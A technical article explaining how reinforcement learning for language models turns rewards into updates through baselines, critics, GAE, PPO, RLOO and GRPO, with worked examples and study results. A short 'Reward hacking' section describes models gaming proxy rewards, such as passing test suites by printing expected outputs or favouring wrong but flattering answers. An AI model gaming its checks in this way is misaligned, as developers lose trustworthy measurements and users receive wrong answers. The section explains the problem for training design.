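# Baselines and advantage estimation in reinforcement learning for language models

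## How a reward becomes an update

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards for its own behaviour. Baselines and advantage estimation convert those rewards into the signal that changes the system's parameters. Developers of large language models use these techniques after pretraining, when a model already predicts text well but has to learn which of its possible answers are good. The training algorithm usually subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, from the raw reward. It then often rescales the difference, spreads it over the words of the answer or discards part of it. The result, called the advantage, determines which answers become more likely and how fast.

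### Policy, prompt and reward

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws an end marker. The probability of the whole answer $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, written $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\theta$ are the model's parameters. In reinforcement learning, this distribution over answers is called the policy. During training, the policy samples answers to a set of prompts, a scorer gives each answer a reward, and an optimizer changes $\theta$ to make high-reward answers more probable.

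The reward has two main sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, give the usual form, the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference between two scores:

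$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If one answer scores one point higher than another, the reward model predicts that it will be preferred about 73 per cent of the time, whether the scores are 0 and 1 or 10 and 11. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes none of the predicted preferences, so the model's zero point is arbitrary. A reward of 10 therefore means little unless we know what an ordinary answer to that prompt would score.

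In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the scorer is a verifier, an automatic check such as an answer key or a test suite, which typically returns 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. Zero has a fixed meaning here, but how much a policy can learn from a reward of 1 depends on how often it already solves the prompt. It has much more to learn from a success if it solves the prompt once in a hundred attempts than if it solves it nine times in ten. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) associates RLHF mainly with style and hard-to-quantify preferences, and RLVR with better performance where answers can be checked.

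### The policy gradient

Training aims to raise the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\, r(x,y)$. The sum runs over every possible answer, far too many to list. The gradient of $J$, the direction in parameter space in which it rises fastest, nevertheless takes a form that sampling can estimate:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\theta J &= \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x) \\
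&= \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)} \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big( r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) \big).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line treats the reward of a given answer as fixed because it does not depend on $\theta$. The second multiplies and divides by the answer's probability. The third uses the identity $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$ to rewrite the sum as an average over answers that the policy produces. The vector $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ points in the direction that makes $y$ more likely. Statisticians call it the score function, a term unrelated to a reward model's scores.

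This is the policy gradient, and REINFORCE is the algorithm that follows from it. REINFORCE samples an answer, multiplies the score function by the reward, and moves the parameters by a small fraction $\alpha$ (the learning rate) of the product. In practice, developers average this product over a batch of prompts and answers before each step. The logarithm of an answer's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities, so the reward multiplies every token's term equally, whether the token is part of the decisive step of a proof or the filler around it.

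### Why a baseline is neutral

Now subtract a number $b$ from every reward. The expected gradient changes by the average of $b$ times the score function, which is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big(b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big) = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities of all answers always sum to one, so subtracting the same $b$ from every answer's reward does not change the expected update. The proof holds for a $b$ of any size, and $b$ may differ from prompt to prompt. However, $b$ must not depend on the sampled answer, because otherwise it could not be moved outside the sum. For example, subtracting each answer's own reward would make every update zero. The proof also assumes that the answers come from the current policy. If they come from an older version and the algorithm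 does not correct for this, the baseline can change the expected update.

The difference $r - b$ is the simplest form of the advantage. The update makes the sampled answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

### Two answers, worth 10 and 11

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A with reward 10 and B with reward 11, and the policy has a single parameter $\theta$, with $\sigma(\theta)$ the probability of B. At $\theta = 0$, the answers are equally likely, and the score function is $+0.5$ for B and $-0.5$ for A. Increasing $\theta$ makes B more likely. The true gradient of the expected reward is $0.25$, which gives a small update towards B.

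Without a baseline, sampling B gives an update of $11 \times 0.5 = 5.5$ and sampling A gives $10 \times (-0.5) = -5$ (before multiplication by the learning rate). Each update makes the sampled answer more probable, and the update is nearly as large for the worse answer as for the better one. The average update, $(5.5 - 5)/2 = 0.25$, equals the true gradient. The variance is $(5.5^2 + 5^2)/2 - 0.25^2 = 27.56$, so the standard deviation is 5.25, or 21 times the true gradient. Averaging independent samples divides the variance by the number of samples, so it would take 441 answers to reduce the standard deviation of the average to the size of the gradient.

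With a baseline of 10.5, the advantages are $-0.5$ for A and $+0.5$ for B. Sampling A gives $(-0.5)\times(-0.5) = 0.25$, and sampling B gives $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Both samples give the true gradient, so the variance is zero.

| Baseline | Update if A comes up | Update if B comes up | Average update | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | +5.5 | 0.25 | 27.56 |
| 10 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
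| 10.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 12 | +1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.56 |

Besides slowing learning, the noise can push it towards the worse output. At a learning rate of 0.1 and without a baseline, one draw of A lowers the probability of B from 50 to 38 per cent, which makes A more likely to be drawn again. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) explains that with two outputs, rewards that are always positive and no baseline, learning resembles a biased random walk, with some chance of settling on the worse output permanently. Any baseline between the two rewards makes every step go towards the better output.

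In this example the variance equals $(b - 10.5)^2/4$. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2001), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, found more generally that the variance under any baseline is the lowest attainable variance plus a weighted squared distance from the best baseline. A rough estimate of the best baseline is therefore often good enough, provided it is closer to the best value than zero is.

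The mean reward was the best baseline here only because the two answers were equally likely. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) derives the best constant baseline as an average of the rewards weighted by the squared size of the score function. Unlikely answers tend to have large score functions, so their rewards count for more. If the policy already gives B a probability of 90 per cent, the mean reward is 10.9 but the best baseline is 10.1. The variance is then 9.18 without a baseline, 0.058 with the mean and zero with the best baseline.

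So subtracting the mean removes more than 99 per cent of the noise in this case, but it isn't guaranteed to do so in others. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) calls the expected reward the variance-minimising baseline, but that is true only if the reward is uncorrelated with the squared size of the score function. If the rewards are 0 and 1 and the better of the two answers has a probability above two thirds, subtracting the mean makes the update of this one-parameter policy noisier than subtracting nothing. A network with billions of parameters and countless possible answers may behave differently, but even a sensible baseline doesn't always reduce variance.

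Most of this theory predates language models. In 1984, Richard Sutton proposed comparing each reward with the average reward, on intuitive rather than analytical grounds. Williams then defined a family of update rules and named it REINFORCE, an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility", in which the offset is the baseline and the eligibility is the score function. He proved that the average update follows the gradient of expected reward for any baseline independent of the output, but acknowledged that his analysis gave no reason to prefer one baseline over another. Peter Dayan had already derived the baseline that minimises variance for two outputs in 1990. It weights each reward by the probability of the other output, which gives the 10.1 above. Williams judged the gain over the plain mean in Dayan's simulations to be slight.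 Weaver and Tao (2013, first published in 2001) showed that for tasks that run indefinitely, the average reward becomes the best constant baseline as the discount factor, the weight on later rewards, approaches one. In their three-state test problem, the best baseline rose from about 0.6 of the average reward at a discount factor of 0.4 to nearly all of it at 0.99. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004) interpreted both baselines and critics (networks that predict the reward still to come) as control variates, a standard device for reducing noise in random sampling.

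### Advantages, older samples and limits on the update

Textbooks define the advantage of an action more strictly, as a difference in expected reward. For a language model, the action is choosing a token, and its advantage is the expected reward after the choice minus the expected reward before it. Nobody can compute either expectation exactly, because each is an average over all the ways the answer might continue, so algorithms have to estimate the advantage. In language-model training, "advantage" more loosely means the reward after subtracting the baseline and applying any scaling. Lambert observes that the main algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and how they limit the size of updates.

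Restraint becomes necessary because sampling is expensive. Data are on-policy if the current policy produced them, and off-policy if another model or an earlier version of the policy did. REINFORCE in its pure form uses each batch for one update and discards it. Developers commonly take between one and four steps per batch, according to Lambert, and after the first of these steps the samples are already slightly out of date. The usual correction multiplies each token's term by the importance ratio, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability at the time of sampling:

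$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

The ratio starts at 1 and drifts as training proceeds. As Shen and colleagues explain, the weights become extreme when the two policies diverge, and the variance that the baseline removed returns by another route. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much of the early work on RLHF, maximises a clipped objective instead:

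$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big( \min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big) \Big).$$

Here $A_t$ is the advantage at token $t$, and the clip function holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Clipping is meant to remove any incentive to push a token's probability far from its value at sampling time. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once it has become more than 20 per cent more likely.

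Clipping limits the movement within one batch but not the total drift over thousands of batches. For that, RLHF normally adds a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left( R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \right),$$

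where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that the policy has made ten times as likely as it was under the reference loses about $2.3\beta$ of its reward. Unlike a baseline, this term depends on the answer, so it does change what the policy learns. Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common with the shift to verifiable rewards, and that many developers of reasoning models switch them off entirely.

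### Reward hacking

One reason for such a penalty is that the reward only approximates what developers want. A model can therefore raise its measured reward without doing the intended task, or while doing it worse, which is called reward hacking. Lambert describes the signal in RLHF as "at best a proxy objective" and warns that optimization tends to overshoot it. A test suite is also a proxy, because a program can pass by recognising the test inputs and printing the expected outputs without solving the problem.

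A baseline can reduce noise in the updates, but it cannot correct errors in the reward. Suppose that in the two-answer example A is correct and plain, B is wrong and flattering, and the reward model gives B the extra point. The calculation does not change, so the expected update favours B under every baseline. A baseline of 10.5 only makes the policy's path to B less noisy.

### Four operations on the reward

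A reward may go through four operations before it updates the parameters. The first, *centring*, subtracts a baseline and is the only one that the neutrality proof covers. *Scaling* divides the centred rewards by a measure of their spread. Rewards of 10 and 11 have a standard deviation of 0.5, so scaling turns their advantages of −0.5 and +0.5 into −1 and +1. Rewards of 0 and 100 would end up with the same advantages. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for reasoning models, centres and scales rewards within the set of answers sampled for one prompt. Because the divisor differs from prompt to prompt, this scaling changes how much weight each prompt gets.

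*Sharing over tokens* determines how much of an answer's advantage each token receives. If a 200-token answer has an advantage of +1, every token may receive the full +1, or 1/200 of it so that long answers carry no more total weight than short ones. If a critic supplies separate estimates along the way, each token may receive a different amount. *Selecting or clipping* removes part of the signal. Selecting drops whole answers or prompts from the batch, while clipping, as in PPO, ignores an update that would move a token's probability too far.

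## Baselines predicted by a trained critic

A single baseline for a whole prompt doesn't reflect how the expected reward changes as the model writes an answer. If a proof starts well and then fails at one wrong step, a single advantage for the whole answer makes the good start less likely along with the mistake. In RLHF, PPO usually uses a critic's predictions as the baseline instead. The critic predicts the remaining reward before each token, so every token can have its own advantage.

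### From predictions to advantages

Let $s_t$ stand for the prompt and all the tokens before position $t$, and $V(s_t)$ for the critic's prediction at that point. Developers usually build the critic from a copy of the fine-tuned model or the reward model, with an output layer that returns one number. The temporal-difference (TD) error measures how far the prediction was off after one more token:

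$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for token $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which is normally 1 for language models. Suppose that the only reward, $R$, arrives at the last token, $T$. The TD error of every earlier token is then the change in the prediction, $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, and that of the last token is $R - V(s_T)$. (In RLHF, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 4* of his course, $r_t$ usually also includes a KL penalty for each token, which the examples below leave out.)

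With a perfect critic, the TD error would equal the token's true advantage. Real critics make mistakes, so PPO normally combines each TD error with later ones. The method is Generalized Advantage Estimation (GAE), from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

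The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight of later errors declines. In practice, the algorithm works backwards from the last token, using $\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda \hat A_{t+1}$.

At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage is the token's own TD error. For every token except the last, it depends only on the critic's predictions, and the actual reward affects it only through what the critic has learned from earlier answers. At $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is $R - V(s_t)$, so the critic serves only as a baseline. Because $V(s_t)$ depends on the text before the token and not on the token itself, the neutrality proof applies, and even a bad critic leaves the expected update unchanged. However, the advantage is noisy because it also reflects the random sampling of all later tokens. A smaller $\lambda$ usually reduces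 this noise but lets the critic's errors introduce a bias that averaging over more answers does not remove.

### A four-token answer

Suppose a verifier accepts a four-token answer, so $R = 1$, and the critic predicts rewards of 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9 before the first, second, third and fourth tokens. The second token looks like a mistake because the predicted reward falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the third looks like a recovery because it rises to 0.9.

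| Token | Prediction before it | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.1 | +0.44 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.3 | +0.36 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | +0.6 | +0.70 | +0.7 |
| 4 | 0.9 | +0.1 | +0.10 | +0.1 |

The update makes the second token less likely at $\lambda = 0$, but at $\lambda = 1$ it makes the token more likely because the answer turned out to be correct. If the critic is right, the $\lambda = 0$ update is better. Over many samples, $\lambda = 1$ would also make the token less likely, since most answers that contain it would fail, but this takes more data.

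Now suppose the critic has learned nothing and predicts 0.5 at every token. At $\lambda = 0$, the advantages are 0, 0, 0 and +0.5, so only the last token receives any signal. At $\lambda = 1$, all four tokens receive +0.5, which is what a single baseline for the prompt would give them.

The critic learns alongside the policy. For each token, training minimises the squared difference between the critic's prediction and the target $\hat A_t + V(s_t)$, which is held fixed during the update. At $\lambda = 1$, the target is the final reward. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the target includes the critic's predictions for later tokens, which is called bootstrapping.

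### Whitening the advantages

Before the policy update, PPO implementations usually whiten the advantages by subtracting the mean over all answer tokens in the batch and dividing by the standard deviation. Lambert writes that this is meant to keep the size of the gradient stable from one batch to the next. Without whitening, a batch with uniformly high or low rewards can produce an overly large update.

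If the four advantages in the $\lambda = 1$ column were a whole batch, their mean would be 0.425 and their standard deviation 0.217. Whitening would turn them into +0.35, −0.12, +1.27 and −1.50, which reverses the sign for two tokens of a correct answer. A real batch contains many answers, and an accurate critic leaves the mean near zero, so whitening mainly rescales the advantages. Because all tokens share one divisor, this rescaling changes the length of the step but not the relative weight of different prompts, unlike GRPO's division within each group.

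### Memory, starting values and fading rewards

PPO with a reward model and a KL penalty keeps four models in memory: the policy, the critic, the reference policy and the reward model. For models with 7 billion parameters, Lambert puts the weights alone at about 14 GB each, or 56 GB in total. Training the critic takes much more memory than storing its weights, because the optimizer stores additional numbers for every parameter. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) puts a 7-billion-parameter critic with its optimizer at 112 GB. RLOO and GRPO don't need a critic because they take the baseline from other answers to the same prompt.

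A critic can also damage training from the first update. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied models that write long chains of reasoning before answering. When these models were trained with PPO, their answers shortened abruptly and accuracy fell. The verifier gave no extra reward for short answers, but earlier tokens had larger positive advantages. The researchers traced this to the common practice of starting the critic as a copy of the reward model. A reward model is trained to score complete answers and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. As a critic, it therefore predicts more reward as the answer grows, whatever the answer contains, and each rise counts as a positive TD error. Yuan and colleagues attribute the collapse in length to the resulting bias towards early tokens.

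Long answers create another difficulty. When the only reward comes at the end and $\gamma = 1$, collecting the terms of GAE gives

$$\hat A_t = \lambda^{T-t} R + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{k-1} V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t).$$

The final reward has a weight of $\lambda^{T-t}$ for token $t$. At the usual $\lambda = 0.95$, this is 0.006 for a token 100 places before the end and about $5 \times 10^{-23}$ for a token 1,000 places before the end. The rest of the weight goes to the critic's later predictions. This would be harmless if those predictions were accurate, but if the critic's training targets use the same $\lambda$, the actual reward also has little effect on its early predictions.

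### Comparing predictions with measured values

The true value of an unfinished answer can be measured, because a language model can resume writing from any point. Kazemnejad and colleagues used this to test critics on mathematics problems. From each reasoning step they sampled 256 continuations and took the share of correct ones as the true value. They counted a critic's prediction as correct if it lay within 0.05 of that measured value. For the critic trained with DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy started low and rose to about 65 per cent during training. The criterion is strict, because the measured value has a standard error of 0.03 for a step with even chances of success. Even a perfect critic would be marked wrong on such a step about one time in nine.

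The critic did worse at comparing alternatives. The researchers sampled five next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the highest value to the best one. For most of training, it performed near chance. Its errors also grew towards the end of the reasoning, where the text differed more from one answer to another. Yet its explained variance, a standard measure of how well a critic's predictions fit the rewards, was between 0.7 and 0.9 across tasks, which would normally indicate a well-trained critic.

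A critic can score well by learning which problems are easy and which answers are generally promising, without learning which step matters. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) calls this pattern "Value Flattening", in which PPO critics preserve differences between answers but fail to track changes in value within an answer. That undermines the main reason for training a critic, since a baseline that needs less compute can also tell easy prompts from hard ones.

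Kazemnejad and colleagues' VinePPO replaces the critic with fresh samples. At each reasoning step, the current policy generates nine continuations, and their average reward serves as $V(s_t)$. The estimates were within 0.05 of the measured value 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Nine samples can be this accurate only because the outcome is nearly settled at most steps; where success and failure are equally likely, the standard error is 0.17. VinePPO used the settings tuned for PPO and changed only the value estimates, so the comparison isolates the effect of replacing the critic. It achieved higher test accuracy than PPO on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, with both DeepSeekMath 7B and the smaller RhoMath 1.1B. Each iteration took up to twice as long as PPO's with the larger model and up to five times as long with the smaller one, but VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in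 about two-thirds of the time with the larger model and one-third with the smaller.

### Pretrained critics and separate values of λ

Yuan and colleagues' method, VC-PPO, keeps the critic but changes how it is trained. They first freeze the policy, sample answers from it and train the critic on the final rewards until its predictions fit. During reinforcement learning, they use $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets, so that the final reward does not fade at earlier tokens, and $\lambda = 0.95$ for the policy's advantages, to limit noise.

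With a limit of 8,000 tokens, a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters solved 5.6 per cent of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, when trained with PPO, 35.8 per cent with GRPO and 41.9 per cent with VC-PPO. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, it solved 38.9 per cent with GRPO and 48.8 per cent with VC-PPO.

With the critic's $\lambda$ kept at 1, the model scored 34.3 per cent when the policy's $\lambda$ was 0.9, 41.3 at 0.95, 41.9 at 0.99 and 29.4 at 1. Even at 0.99, the final reward's weight falls to 0.00004 at a distance of 1,000 tokens. A fading reward in the policy's advantages is therefore tolerable if the critic has learned from rewards that do not fade. The run described as lacking separate $\lambda$s also scored 29.4, and its result on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, matches that of the run with $\lambda = 1$ throughout. Its low score therefore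 appears to result from noisier policy updates, not from a fading reward in the critic's targets.

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, took the repair further. They observed that a fixed $\lambda$ suits either short or long answers but not both, and made the policy's $\lambda$ depend on the answer's length $\ell$:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha \ell}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05.$$

This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. The weights $1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots$ sum to roughly $\alpha\ell$, so the advantage of an early token depends mainly on the TD errors over the next twentieth of the answer. That is about 500 tokens in a 10,000-token answer, compared with 20 at a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95. The final reward has a weight of only about two billionths at the first token, so advantages at the beginning of the answer still depend on the critic.

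VAPO scored 60 on the 2024 AIME with a Qwen2.5 32B model, against 5 for ordinary PPO. Yue and colleagues then removed one component at a time:

| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| VAPO | 60 |
| Without length-dependent λ | 45 |
| Without separate λs for critic and policy | 33 |
| Without critic pretraining | 11 |
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |

The critic's preparation evidently matters a great deal in VAPO. The evidence that a method with a critic beats a good one without is weaker. Yue and colleagues compare VAPO's score of 60 with a reported 50 for DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, but VAPO also includes changes unrelated to the critic. One is an extra term, absent from DAPO, that trains the model to imitate its own correct answers. Without that term, VAPO scored 54.

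Other researchers have changed the form of the critic. *Start Classifying* (2026) treats value prediction as classification instead of fitting a single number by squared error. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) tests generative critics, which produce their estimate by generating text. It reports that methods with critics need fewer samples than those without, and that generative critics outperform conventional ones in longer training.

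### When a critic is worth its price

Critics have a strong record outside language modelling. In *Learning Without Critics?*, de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025) compared PPO with GRPO and several simpler baselines on five classical control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a simulated humanoid walk. They trained each version on ten random seeds, for a million steps each. PPO with a critic clearly outperformed every critic-free version on all tasks except CartPole, the pole-balancing task. There, PPO often reached the maximum score and then deteriorated, though the researchers suspect better tuning might have prevented this.

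However, the design favoured the critic. GRPO is meant to compare attempts that start from the same state, but these groups mixed episodes with different starting states. Groups of 8 generally did better than larger ones, which suggests that the comparisons were poor. PPO also used a discount factor of 0.99 and updated after 128 steps per environment, whereas the critic-free versions in the main comparison used no discounting and waited for full episodes. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, none of the critic-free versions learned until the researchers lowered the discount factor.

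Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, removed several of these differences. Their GRPO groups share a starting state or prompt, both methods receive only a final reward, and both use the same policy objective. Across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, they varied the batch size $B$, the number of answers or episodes per update. They describe each method by two quantities: its alignment $c$, the cosine of the angle between its average update and the true gradient, and its noise scale $\nu$. The expected cosine between one batch's update and the true gradient is then approximately

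$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

Suppose a critic gives $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, while a group baseline gives $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 100 answers per batch, the expected cosine is 0.57 for the critic's update and 0.30 for the group's. With 10,000 answers, the figures are 0.80 and 0.95. The two methods are equal at 1,500 answers, and the group baseline does better with larger batches because averaging over more answers reduces noise but not the critic's bias.

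The training runs broadly followed this pattern. On mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best PPO version beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batch sizes of 4 and 16, while GRPO matched or beat every PPO version at 1,024 and 4,096. GRPO overtook the PPO versions whose advantages relied heavily on the critic's predictions, but only drew level with those that relied on them lightly. In the control tasks, GRPO needed larger batches to catch up with PPO when episodes were longer. On HalfCheetah with 200-step episodes, the PPO versions that relied lightly on the critic still led at the largest batch size.

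Wei and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to do computer tasks through a command line, over up to 64 turns. PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512 attempts, and all versions were within 0.6 points of each other at 2,048. PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512 while using about a quarter of the GPU-hours, 91 against 342. At 2,048 attempts, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29 per cent less computation. These figures come from one training run per setting. Wei and colleagues also pretrained the critics and gave them information hidden from the policy, such as reference solutions or the tests used for grading. An ordinary critic without these advantages would probably save less computation.

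A critic is most likely to be worth the extra compute when each attempt takes so much compute that a developer can sample only a few hundred per update, as with agents that work through many steps. Even then, the critic needs pretraining on the policy's own answers and training targets that preserve the final reward. For short problems whose answers take little compute to verify, using the same compute to sample more answers usually helps more.

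## Baselines taken from other sampled answers

Without a critic, developers have to estimate the expected reward from the rewards of other answers. This is easy with language models because developers can sample more answers to the same prompt as often as the budget allows. They can use the rewards of the policy's most predictable answer, other random answers to the same prompt, answers to other prompts, or answers sampled earlier in training. These methods usually give every token in an answer the same advantage.

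### The greedy answer

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *ReMax*, generate two answers to each prompt. One is a random sample $y$. The other is the greedy answer $\bar y$, which the model produces by choosing the most probable token at every step. The advantage of the random answer is

$$A = r(x,y) - r(x,\bar y).$$

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains that the name ReMax combines REINFORCE with argmax, the operator that picks the most probable token. The greedy answer depends on the prompt and the policy but not on the random sample, so using its reward as a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. This requires generating one more answer per prompt and scoring it with the reward model, and the policy does not train on that answer.

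Li and colleagues argue that critics are useful when results take a long time to arrive, and that language models don't have this problem. A game of StarCraft II can take an hour, so it is valuable to predict the result early. A language model with fewer than 7 billion parameters usually finishes an answer within ten seconds, and the only reward that matters arrives at the end. With Llama-2-7B, their method, ReMax, needed about 46 per cent less GPU memory than PPO and ran about 1.6 times as fast, even though it generates an extra answer to compute the baseline. It also avoided the noisy gradients and poor rewards they saw when training a smaller model, OPT-1.3B, using REINFORCE without a baseline.

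However, the reward for one answer can be a poor estimate of the average reward, especially when a verifier scores each answer 0 or 1. Suppose the policy solves a prompt 30 per cent of the time. If the greedy answer is wrong, the baseline is 0, which is the same as having none. If it is right, the baseline is 1, so correct answers get an advantage of 0 and wrong ones get −1. The mean squared advantage, a rough measure of the noise in the update, is 0.3 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. With the true pass rate as the baseline, it would be 0.21.

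### The mean of the other answers

RLOO samples $G$ answers to a prompt and trains on all of them. The baseline for each answer is the mean reward of the others:

$$A_i^{\text{LOO}} = r_i - \bar r_{-i}, \qquad \bar r_{-i} = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i} r_j.$$

Because the model samples the answers independently, $\bar r_{-i}$ does not depend on answer $i$, so using it as a baseline does not change the expected gradient. Each prompt requires $G$ generations and $G$ rewards, but every answer serves both as training data and as part of the baseline for the others.

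Kool and colleagues proposed this estimator in 2019. In *Back to Basics* (2024), Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues applied it to RLHF. They trained Pythia-6.9B to summarise posts from the TL;DR dataset, and both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations meant to be helpful and harmless. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with reference answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won.

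| Method | Baseline | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, G = 4 | Mean of the other three answers | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, G = 2 | The other answer | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE | Average of all rewards so far | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Critic | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | Critic | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

RLOO with four answers beat PPO by 10 to 32 points, but the baseline explains only part of this. The vanilla policy gradient keeps PPO's critic, sets $\lambda = 1$ and removes clipping and the importance ratio. With Llama, these changes alone accounted for 20 of the 32 points. In a separate test of PPO with Llama, the reward fell steadily as Ahmadian and colleagues lowered $\lambda$ from 1 to 0, so relying on the critic's predictions appears to have done more harm than the noise it removed would have. They attribute this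 to pretraining, because a fine-tuned model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens, which keeps the noise low.

The PPO result for Llama also looks unusually weak. Its replies averaged 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO with four answers, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. RLOO needs more samples per prompt. Ahmadian and colleagues used no human judges and did not study whether the policies exploited errors in the reward model.

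The comparison with RAFT, which samples several answers and trains only on the best one, is a fairer test of sampling efficiency. RLOO with two answers per prompt matched or exceeded the reward of RAFT with four. Adding strong random noise to the reward model's scores also reduced RLOO's reward less than RAFT's. Noise can easily change which answer ranks first, and therefore which one RAFT trains on.

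### The mean of the whole group

GRPO also samples $G$ answers and trains on all of them, but it subtracts the mean of the whole group, $\bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_j r_j$, before dividing by the group's standard deviation. Each answer therefore contributes to its own baseline, which the neutrality proof does not allow. The consequence is simple, however. The rewards of the other answers sum to $G\bar r - r_i$, so

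$$
\begin{aligned}
r_i - \bar r_{-i} &= r_i - \frac{G\bar r - r_i}{G-1} = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i - \bar r), \\
r_i - \bar r &= \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - \bar r_{-i}).
\end{aligned}
$$

With $G$ sampled answers per prompt, the group-mean advantage is the leave-one-out advantage multiplied by $(G-1)/G$. For example, if four answers have rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean reward is 0.5, so a correct answer has a group-mean advantage of 0.5. The other three answers have a mean reward of 1/3, so its leave-one-out advantage is 0.667, and three-quarters of that is 0.5. A wrong answer has a group-mean advantage of −0.5 and a leave-one-out advantage of −0.667.

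If all groups have the same size, this factor is the same for every answer and every prompt. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation is therefore equivalent to RLOO with a lower learning rate. The rate is 50 per cent lower for groups of two and 1.6 per cent lower for groups of 64.

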